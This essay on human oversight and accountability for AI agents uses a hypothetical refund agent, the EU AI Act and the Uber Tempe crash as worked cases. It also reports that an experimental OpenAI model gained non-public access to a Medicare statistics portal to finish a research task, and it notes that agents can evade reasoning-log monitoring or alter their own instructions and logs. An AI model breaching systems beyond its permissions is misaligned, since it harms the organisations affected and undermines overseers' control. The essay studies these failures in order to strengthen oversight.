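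The refund agent could pass its test on 500 old claims in the same way. If most of the genuine claims in that set came with close-up photographs, the agent may be treating any close-up as proof of damage. The retailer can check this with pairs of claims that differ in one fact. The decision should change when a different delivery date makes the claim late, but not when the customer's name changes from Smith to Silva.

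Tracking doesn't require the agent to follow the reviewer's reasons, since the relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators. Tracking also doesn't make the outcome good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because he has control of it. A manager who sets up the agent to refuse valid claims from customers who rarely complain is culpable for the same reason.

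Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody in this case meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

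This could easily happen at the retailer. The developer's engineers may know that the model can't tell a new photograph from an old one, but regard refunds as the retailer's business. Lindqvist has signed the ownership record but believes the agent checks photographs. Her signature shows that she knows she is responsible, but not that she understands the agent. Before signing, she should see the agent's worst known failures and spend an afternoon trying to make it fail.

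Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can also exercise control earlier and from a distance. Their view suits AI agents better because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues, nobody can approve every action of an agent that plans and acts across a long task. People can also control an agent by changing its surroundings. A separate lane would keep a self-driving car away from cyclists it can't handle safely, and the retailer could limit the agent to claims where the warehouse has already scanned the returned goods.

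The account is less helpful for deciding which person should answer. If Lindqvist understands the agent and accepts responsibility for it, the tracing condition is met even if the reviewer understands nothing. That may be good enough for the system as a whole, but it doesn't make it fair to question the reviewer about the sofa.

### What the overseer herself needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an individual overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

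Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A disconnected stop button doesn't provide it, and neither does a "refuse" button if the agent pays anyway. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which interventions exist and what they would do. If "pause" leaves payments already in the queue untouched, the reviewer must know that, but she needn't understand the model's internal workings.

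Self-control means an overseer can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues therefore treat some lapses of attention as a fault in the job. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A reviewer may lack these intentions if her bonus depends on clearing 80 claims a day.

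On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. A reviewer who approves everything to leave early is responsible but ineffective, while one without enough time or information is neither.

It would be odd if the condition of knowledge excused a reviewer who didn't know the photograph was false because she never opened it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by asking whether a person is "in the position to understand". It seems best to apply their wording to the reviewer too, and ask what she could have found out with reasonable effort in the time she had.

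People in these jobs may notice when their control is only nominal. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about how people felt, and don't show that having a choice would have made anyone better at preventing crashes.

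### Checks the retailer can run

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, because workload, incomplete information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. The retailer could test each of the four conditions before launch and again every quarter:

| Condition | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Refuse a test claim from a reviewer's own account ten seconds before the deadline; pause the agent on a Sunday | The payment goes out anyway, or the software demands a manager's password |
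| Epistemic access | Put known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer catches | She misses many, or can't say what is wrong with the claims she refuses |
| Self-control | Compare the catch rate in the first and last hours of a shift | The rate falls, or reviews get much shorter |
| Fitting intentions | List what a reviewer gains or loses by refusing a payment | Bonuses for speed; a long form for refusals and one click for approvals |

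Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to justify decisions can make overseers more attentive, but that those who must file a report whenever they override the system may let errors through. The retailer can avoid this by asking the reviewer to explain every decision in one sentence, whether or not it overrides the system.

The most informative of these tests is to put known errors in the queue, or "seed" them. The retailer can use invented claims, as in the 16:55 test of the handover, but with a wrong recommendation from the agent. It should also seed valid claims, because a reviewer who refuses every claim would catch every error. Ordinary records can't replace this test, because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a log that contains only "accept" and "reject" doesn't show whether the reviewer checked carefully or rubber-stamped.

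A handful of seeded errors is too few to measure reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 8 out of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to about 67% to 89%. At three seeded errors a day, reaching 50 takes 17 working days.

The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. If every false photograph carries a visible watermark, the catch rate will be high but won't show how well reviewers spot real errors. The agent's own past mistakes, such as the refunds it paid under the ambiguous clause, are a better source. Some errors should occur in an earlier step, such as a tidy summary based on another customer's order. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and a claim with this kind of error would show whether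 reviewers open the original documents.

Reviewers should know that the retailer seeds errors, but not which claims are invented. A reviewer who catches far fewer than her colleagues may need training, but if all of them catch 30%, the cause is more likely to be the queue or the screen. Even a high catch rate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to seed, and the parking department would not have seeded a permit photographed through tinted glass.

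### Why oversight decays

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem in "Ironies of Automation", her 1983 paper on industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to supervise the automation. The machine does the easy work, and operators do whatever the designers couldn't automate. They get little practice, so their skills fade, and they are least prepared when they have to take over in the hardest cases. Meanwhile, they have to watch for failures that almost never happen, which people can do well for only about half an hour.

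This gets worse as agents improve. The retailer's two reviewers each handle 60 of the 120 daily referrals. If the agent gets 2% of them wrong, each reviewer sees an error or two most days. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.2%, each sees one about every eight working days. The retailer would lose less money, but its reviewers would have far less reason to expect an error in the claim in front of them.

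Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of checking for oneself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people flying with automated advice cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also mentions a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

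Sterz and colleagues point out that some of this is rational. If a system is nearly always right, it makes sense to attend to something else, and if nothing bad happens for a while, people learn to be careless. But *Autonomous Research Agents* describes research in which people who overestimated their own skill relied on AI too little. A reviewer like that would overturn correct refund decisions.

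Evidence about people who oversee AI agents at work is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, criticizes most controlled studies for setting artificial checking tasks and relying on proxy measures. More encouragingly, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which studies how people locate errors in the work of agents that operate a computer, cites Shao and colleagues' finding that people and agents performed better when they collaborated. The retailer cannot predict from these studies how much its reviewers' catch rate will fall after six months of mostly correct claims, so it has to keep measuring it.

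Some remedies are fairly easy to adopt. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes overseers to real system errors. They also suggest having the overseer form her own view before she sees the system's answer, which seems to reduce the answer's influence on her judgement, though people like such systems less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers are more likely to want to do their job well if they find it satisfying. The retailer could have each reviewer decide ten ordinary claims a day from scratch, which would keep her in practice and give her a sense of what a normal claim looks like. At five minutes a claim, the two reviewers would spend 100 minutes a day on this between them.

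### Two reviewers and 960 minutes

The two reviewers work eight hours each, so they have 960 minutes a day between them. At five minutes per claim, 120 referrals take 600 minutes. They need the other 360 for breaks, training, seeded claims and the occasional case that takes an hour.

After the bad weekend, the audit committee asks for more human oversight. The policy manager lowers the referral limit, and referrals rise to 300 a day, but nobody hires another reviewer. Even if the two reviewers never take a break, they now have only 960 ÷ 300 = 3.2 minutes per claim. In the next round of seeded errors, they catch 30%, down from 80%.

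Reviews have become cheaper, since 3.2 minutes of staff time costs $2.56 instead of $4. But each one achieves less. With the agent still wrong on 2% of claims, the claim value at which a review pays for itself is now:

$2.56 ÷ (0.02 × 0.30) ≈ $427

The earlier figure was $250. The manager has lowered the limit for referring claims just as the value that justifies a review has gone up.

When referrals rise from 120 to 300 a day, the agent's errors among them rise from 2.4 to 6, but the number the reviewers catch falls from 1.92 to 1.8. The retailer's daily spending on reviews rises from $480 to $768. Because the lower limit mostly adds smaller claims, the money saved by catching errors probably falls by a larger percentage than the number caught.

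Faster reviews are sometimes the right choice. If the catch rate had fallen only to 60%, the break-even claim would have dropped to about $213, and the reviewers would have caught 3.6 errors a day. The 30% here is an invented figure, and the retailer can only find out how far its own catch rate would fall by measuring it. At five minutes per claim, the two reviewers can handle at most 192 referrals a day, and 300 would need more than three people.

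If the reviewers miss errors that take five minutes to find, the manager who lowered the limit should now have to explain why, and so should Lindqvist, who approved the change without adding staff. A reviewer who notices that her queue has grown too long for her to handle should say so, and the retailer should record when she did.

### What experienced users do

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, according to usage data from Anthropic. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

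On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have been stopping to ask at the right moments.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, supervision becomes better targeted. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

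The same figures are also consistent with users paying less attention. Bainbridge would have expected people to stop checking a tool that usually works. A rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because users may interrupt without having caught an error. Only 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample provided missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however closely they are watched.

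The comparison itself has problems. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may just be people finding the setting that changes this. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users are probably unusually enthusiastic about the tool.

Both readings may be true of the same person, who watches a risky database change closely and ignores an hour of routine edits. To test whether users pay attention to the right things, someone would have to plant errors in auto-approved sessions and compare how many new and experienced users catch. Without that test, the first reading seems somewhat more plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. It is much less plausible for refund reviewers. If their approval rate climbs from 90% to 98% over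 six months, the agent may have improved or they may have stopped checking, and Lindqvist won't be able to tell which from their ordinary work.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly about developers, which the Act calls providers. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

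- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

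The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace.

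Of the four conditions, the two articles best address power and knowledge. They are weaker on self-control. A deployer could argue that two well-trained reviewers with a stop button satisfy the law even if they face 300 claims a day, although "necessary support" ought to include enough time. Neither article mentions what overseers gain or lose by objecting. Asking overseers to remain aware of automation bias is also a modest demand, since people can know about the bias and still be subject to it. Above all, neither article expressly requires anyone to measure a catch rate. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support such a requirement, and the Commission is due to issue guidelines on both articles.

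These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act), and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

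The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review's examples from Annex III are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, none of which covers refunds. An AI system that used the seeded claims to decide which reviewers to promote might well be high-risk. The retailer can still use the two articles as a checklist, but completing it is not evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

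### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies as a result legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because a human in the process gives a false sense of security. Agencies and suppliers can then shift the blame for failures onto the frontline staff who were supposed to catch them.

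One reason, as in the refund queue, is time pressure. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. His criticism is more serious for governments than for the retailer because a benefit claimant, unlike a customer, can't go elsewhere.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Human operators have sometimes caught errors in automated systems, and researchers are learning which designs help. In one design, the software offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks this has made decisions more accurate. This result shows that people can improve decisions when the system gives them a manageable job, but not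 that ordinary legal requirements for oversight produce such systems.

Anthropic argues instead that the law shouldn't require people to approve every action. It thinks such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and wants them to focus on whether people can effectively monitor and intervene. This position accepts much of Green's argument, which also doubts that a required human step achieves much. Anthropic also sells agents, and its proposal leaves open who would check that customers can actually intervene.

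A third reply is that dropping the requirement wouldn't improve a bad algorithm and would just remove the people who might have stopped it. This is true, but Green also wants institutions to take over the main burden from individual overseers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

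Green seems right about rules that only require a person to be present. His objection is much weaker against oversight that someone has tested, and his own proposal depends on such tests being possible. The retailer has no voters to consult, but it could follow the same order, with Lindqvist showing the audit committee the results of a seeded trial before the agent pays its first claim. If the reviewers caught only 30% of the errors, she would have to set the agent's payment limits assuming they would miss most of its mistakes.

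## Investigating a failure and judging blame

Reviewers who catch 80% of the refund agent's errors will eventually miss an expensive one. The retailer then has to find out what happened before it decides who, if anyone, deserves blame. It will be tempted to pick a suspect first, because that makes it easier to choose which records to read. But if it starts with the weekend reviewer, it will study her approvals and may never check when the model changed.

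### The order of an inquiry

The most urgent job is to preserve the records. Lindqvist should pause the agent without restarting or updating it, because a restart may erase the files that hold its plan. Some evidence also expires. The ownership record requires the developer to keep an old model available for only 30 days, so an inquiry that begins in the sixth week can't run it.

Investigators can then reconstruct what the agent did and under whose authority. In the refund case, the agent was allowed to pay refunds, followed instructions the manager had written, and ran on a model the developer had supplied. Nobody had broken into it. Investigators can therefore rule out the explanation that the agent "went rogue".

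Next, investigators should establish who could have known about the problem and acted on it at each hour. The developer knew on Thursday that the model had changed. The manager knew he had rewritten the instructions, but may not have known that one clause was ambiguous. The reviewer saw a few odd payments on Saturday, when about half the money had yet to go out.

Blame should be judged only after the reconstruction is finished, and preferably by different people. The engineers need everyone to talk freely, and people are less likely to do so if the engineers will also recommend who loses their job. At the retailer, the engineers could write up the facts and the audit committee could decide who was to blame.

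### What the logs need to contain

A list of payments is enough to measure the loss but not to explain it. For the refund agent, the retailer would need at least the following:

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Every version of the model, instructions, tools and permissions, with the time of each change and who made it | Whether something changed just before the failure |
| Each claim as the agent received it, including photographs and whatever its tools returned | Whether the agent had the facts it needed |
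| Each action, with the credential it used and the person or agent that requested it | Who had authorised it |
| Each referral: when the agent sent it, and when somebody opened and answered it | Whether a person had a real chance to act |
| What the reviewer's screen showed, and how many other claims were waiting | What she could reasonably have noticed |
| Warnings, complaints and pauses, with the names of those who received or ordered them | Who knew that something was wrong |

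Companies probably lack the fifth of these records most often, because engineers tend to log what the software does and not what a person could see. Without it, the log shows that the reviewer gave approval but contains nothing she could use to defend her decision.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite their own operating instructions, and an agent with that much access could also alter its log, even by accident while tidying up files. The people under investigation shouldn't be able to edit the log either.

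### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation after a failure is only a lead, because the agent writes it afterwards from the record. Reasoning logged while the agent was working is better evidence, though still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but the result shows that a reasoning log can omit a factor that changed the agent's decision.

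An experiment is harder to fool. The retailer can run the 200 claims again, with payment disabled, using both models and both versions of the instructions. Because a model's answers vary randomly, it should run each combination several times and take the average. Suppose the numbers of wrong payments come out like this:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 11 |
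| New model | 9 | 187 |

Neither change did much harm alone. The manager's new wording worked with the old model, and the developer's new model worked with the old wording. The failure occurred because nobody tested the two changes together, so investigators should ask whose job that was. The agent's apology was incomplete because it mentioned only the ambiguous clause.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure and gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's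 public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

Documents tabled in parliament allow a fairly exact account of who knew what, and when. This timeline follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old runs | OpenAI |
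| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | Still only OpenAI, because the email goes unnoticed |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | The cybersecurity team at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 14 September | The team begins to test the claim, and its head alerts colleagues | Technology executives at the agency |
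| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness | The same people |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The news took the last nine days to pass through the Australian government.

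OpenAI is most clearly to blame for the 29-day delay, because it knew about the failure and could have sent an email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Waiting for facts could justify a delay of a day or two, but it doesn't explain a month, or the choice of a public tip-off inbox for news of this kind.

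The 54 days are harder to judge. OpenAI couldn't report a breach it didn't know about, but it had chosen to run a model with internet access and reduced safeguards, and it failed to notice what the model did online. It found the breach only because another of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which prompted a review of earlier activity. The review was possible because the company had kept records of its runs, and if it had deleted June's logs in July, the breach might never have been found.

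Early accounts can also be wrong. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. This is a reason to date every account and correct it openly, but it doesn't justify delaying the first one.

### Who answered to whom

For Bovens, accountability requires an actor to explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Nearly all of these elements were present by October. OpenAI was the actor, and its main forum was parliament's joint select committee on AI. OpenAI explained itself in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, and then in person at the hearing. Committee members questioned Kwon, and the chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly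 unacceptable". The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, had already said that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, treats his absence as a way of escaping some of the publicity. His absence also matters for accountability, though less than it might seem. As strategy chief, Kwon could explain why the company waited to disclose, and he did. He and Altman are less obvious people to ask why nobody was watching the agent in June. The best witness on that would be whoever was in charge of the training run.

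The Australian government also had to explain its handling of the email, which went unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the top of government. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined this in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for recognising an incident of this kind.

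The finding is reasonably candid, but the government was judging itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Services Australia was among the bodies that helped run the review, and at first the government released only the recommendations. The emails and text messages came out because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Without them, parliament would have had to rely on accounts from OpenAI and the agency, the two organisations whose conduct was in question.

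Consequences are the weakest part of the response. OpenAI has mainly apologised and sat through an unpleasant hearing, and in October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Most of the government's measures concern future incidents. It accepted all 18 recommendations, including that it consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a time limit and look at options for an offence of failing to prevent them. It plans a new regulator (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026) and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It also ordered its own departments to check their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

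### Encouraging disclosure without giving up sanctions

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. A body that relies on those it investigates for information has to be careful about punishing them for providing it.

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Software companies have a similar practice, the "blameless post-mortem", in which engineers describe their mistakes on the understanding that nobody will discipline them.

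Such schemes are hard to judge, partly because a successful one can increase the number of recorded errors. When Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in hospital units in the 1990s, the units with better leadership recorded more errors. She attributed this to nurses there feeling safer reporting them. If the retailer promises not to punish its reviewers and they then report twice as many mistakes, it won't know at first whether more mistakes are happening or more are being reported.

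The case for sanctions is that without them an actor can stop disclosing things as soon as they become embarrassing. Protection from blame also benefits managers, since an inquiry that names no one may conclude that "communication could have been better" and let a manager who ignored three warnings keep his job.

The two approaches conflict less than they appear to, as some arithmetic shows. Let R be what a company loses by reporting an incident, F what it loses if it keeps quiet and someone finds out, and q the chance that someone does. A company that cares only about money will report when:

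R < q × F

Suppose reporting an incident costs $1 million in fines and bad publicity, and there is a 5% chance that anyone else would discover it. The penalty for staying silent and being found out then has to exceed $20 million for reporting to be the less expensive choice. If the regulator is lenient with those who report, and the cost of reporting falls to $200,000, the penalty only has to exceed $4 million. Leniency reduces the penalty needed, but some penalty is still necessary.

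A time limit also has a flaw if it starts when a company discovers an incident, because a company that never reads its logs would never be late. If the limit were three days from discovery, OpenAI's would have expired by 15 August, almost four weeks before it sent the email, but the first 54 days, before it discovered the incident, wouldn't have counted. The law therefore also needs to require companies to look for incidents, which is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

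Suppose the retailer's reviewer realises on Sunday morning that the payments she let through on Saturday were wrong. If she speaks up at once, she may save the retailer about $5,000, half the weekend's loss. But if she expects to lose her job for it, she has a reason to hope nobody notices. The retailer should promise in advance not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly, but the promise shouldn't cover hiding a mistake or deliberately ignoring a duty.

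### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in a 2019 article with that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person in an automated system may similarly take the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers at the person's expense. This may happen by accident or by design.

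One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators thought it was closed, and their response made the accident worse. A presidential commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, but it also found faults in the operators' training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

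The idea of a crumple zone is a useful warning to investigators, because the nearest human is easy to find and usually did do something wrong in a narrow sense, as the operators did when they misread the light. But the idea doesn't define how much blame is too much, and a careless operator can also claim to be a crumple zone. To decide whether someone received too much blame, we have to compare it with the control they had.

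### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also delayed hard braking for a second after detecting an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

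Even so, the board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did.

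In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. A judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, though commentators often present her as a perfect one. She had a brake, a clear view of the road if she looked up, and only one task, so she had much more control than the Three Mile Island operators did. Bainbridge would point out that nobody can watch a reliable machine for hours without losing concentration, and the company had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. But choosing to look at a phone is different from losing concentration, and it seems fair to blame her for that choice.

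The division of blame looks unfair. Uber's managers decided to use one operator per car instead of two, switched off the emergency braking and didn't check the recordings. They had time to think about these decisions, and none of them faced a criminal charge. Vasquez's own fault doesn't reduce theirs. The difference may be partly because it is easier to prove that one person was looking at a phone than that a dozen office decisions amounted to a crime. But a company that looked only at the criminal case would learn to hire more careful drivers and could miss the need to bring back the second operator.

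### How people divide blame

Onlookers may blame a human more than a machine when both contributed to a failure. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues had people read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had two drivers, each either a person or a machine, and one could override the other. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when a human and a machine both made errors, they blamed the machine less than the human.

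Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that letting juries set the standards for these cars would be risky. Tempe was a case of this type, since both the software and the operator failed. But the study's participants read a paragraph online, while a jury would hear several days of evidence, and views about machines may have changed since 2020.

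In newer experiments with AI, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, mentioning a developer lowered participants' ratings of the human user. If that carries over to real inquiries, a report on the bad weekend that names the reviewer on page one and the developer in an appendix will probably turn readers against the reviewer, even if every sentence is true. Kropp and colleagues found that managers held individual people less accountable when the AI was presented as an employee. Whether the nearest human gets the blame therefore depends on how someone tells the story, which is one more reason to settle the facts before anyone writes it.

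These studies measure what people say about invented cases, not how companies treat their own overseers after a failure. The best available evidence on that comes from interviews.

### Accountability without authority

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems at work: six doctors, five bankers and loan officers, and five people whose work was organised around scheduling, hiring or other management software. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers sorted what people said into 102 categories, and a second reader who checked a sample agreed closely with the sorting.

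They then asked who made the decisions in each workplace and who had to answer for them, and found three roles for the AI. In healthcare it was an *assistant*. For example, it flagged a possible bleed on a scan, and the doctor decided. The doctors had both the authority and the accountability, so they mainly wanted help with checking. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan differed from its training data. He also complained that experts and trainees got the same explanation, though experts need a quick signal and trainees need the reasoning.

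In finance the AI was an *arbiter* that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell the customer. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and could only apologize. Two branch managers had seen refusals that seemed to ignore the reason for a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, but the software gave them little opportunity to add the missing facts. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record".

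In the remaining jobs the AI was a *manager*. It assigned shifts or recommended a candidate, and people who departed from its output had to be ready to justify it. A recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A worker at a chain wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar, and explaining a single shift could not have answered that. The worker also missed talking to managers and colleagues, now that the system did the coordinating. An analyst on the other side was frustrated with people who ignored the schedule and disrupted everyone else's work.

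Lee and colleagues call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. It was most visible among the bankers. Lee and colleagues also cite research on front-line supervisors who are held accountable for the results of management software that they can't fully understand or contest.

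The interviews show convincingly that such jobs exist, but don't show how common they are. Sixteen people is a small sample, and each role came almost entirely from one industry, so some of what looks like the effect of an arbiter may be an effect of working in banking. The researchers didn't speak to customers or to the executives who chose the systems. The same sessions supplied material for a paper published in 2024, so the interviews took place before today's agents existed, and most of the systems were scoring or scheduling programs that wouldn't count as AI agents in the sense used here. "Accountability" is also used more loosely than in Bovens's definition, which requires a forum that can impose consequences. A customer who demands an explanation for a refused loan can make a banker's job unpleasant, but can't discipline anyone.

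The retailer has at least one explainer-of-record, the employee who phones the marketplace seller about a refund the agent has charged to his account. If she can see only "claim approved", she'll be embarrassed, as the loan officer was. She needs to know which clause the agent applied and what evidence would change the result, and she needs the power to reopen the case. Lee and colleagues suggest asking, before a system goes live, where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable, and what the workers will need as a result. Lindqvist could write all three answers on the back of the ownership record.

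### When it is fair to blame an overseer

The conditions for real control, which are time, information, power and being in a fit state to use them, supply most of a fairness test. Before the audit committee blames the Saturday reviewer for letting bad payments through, it should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

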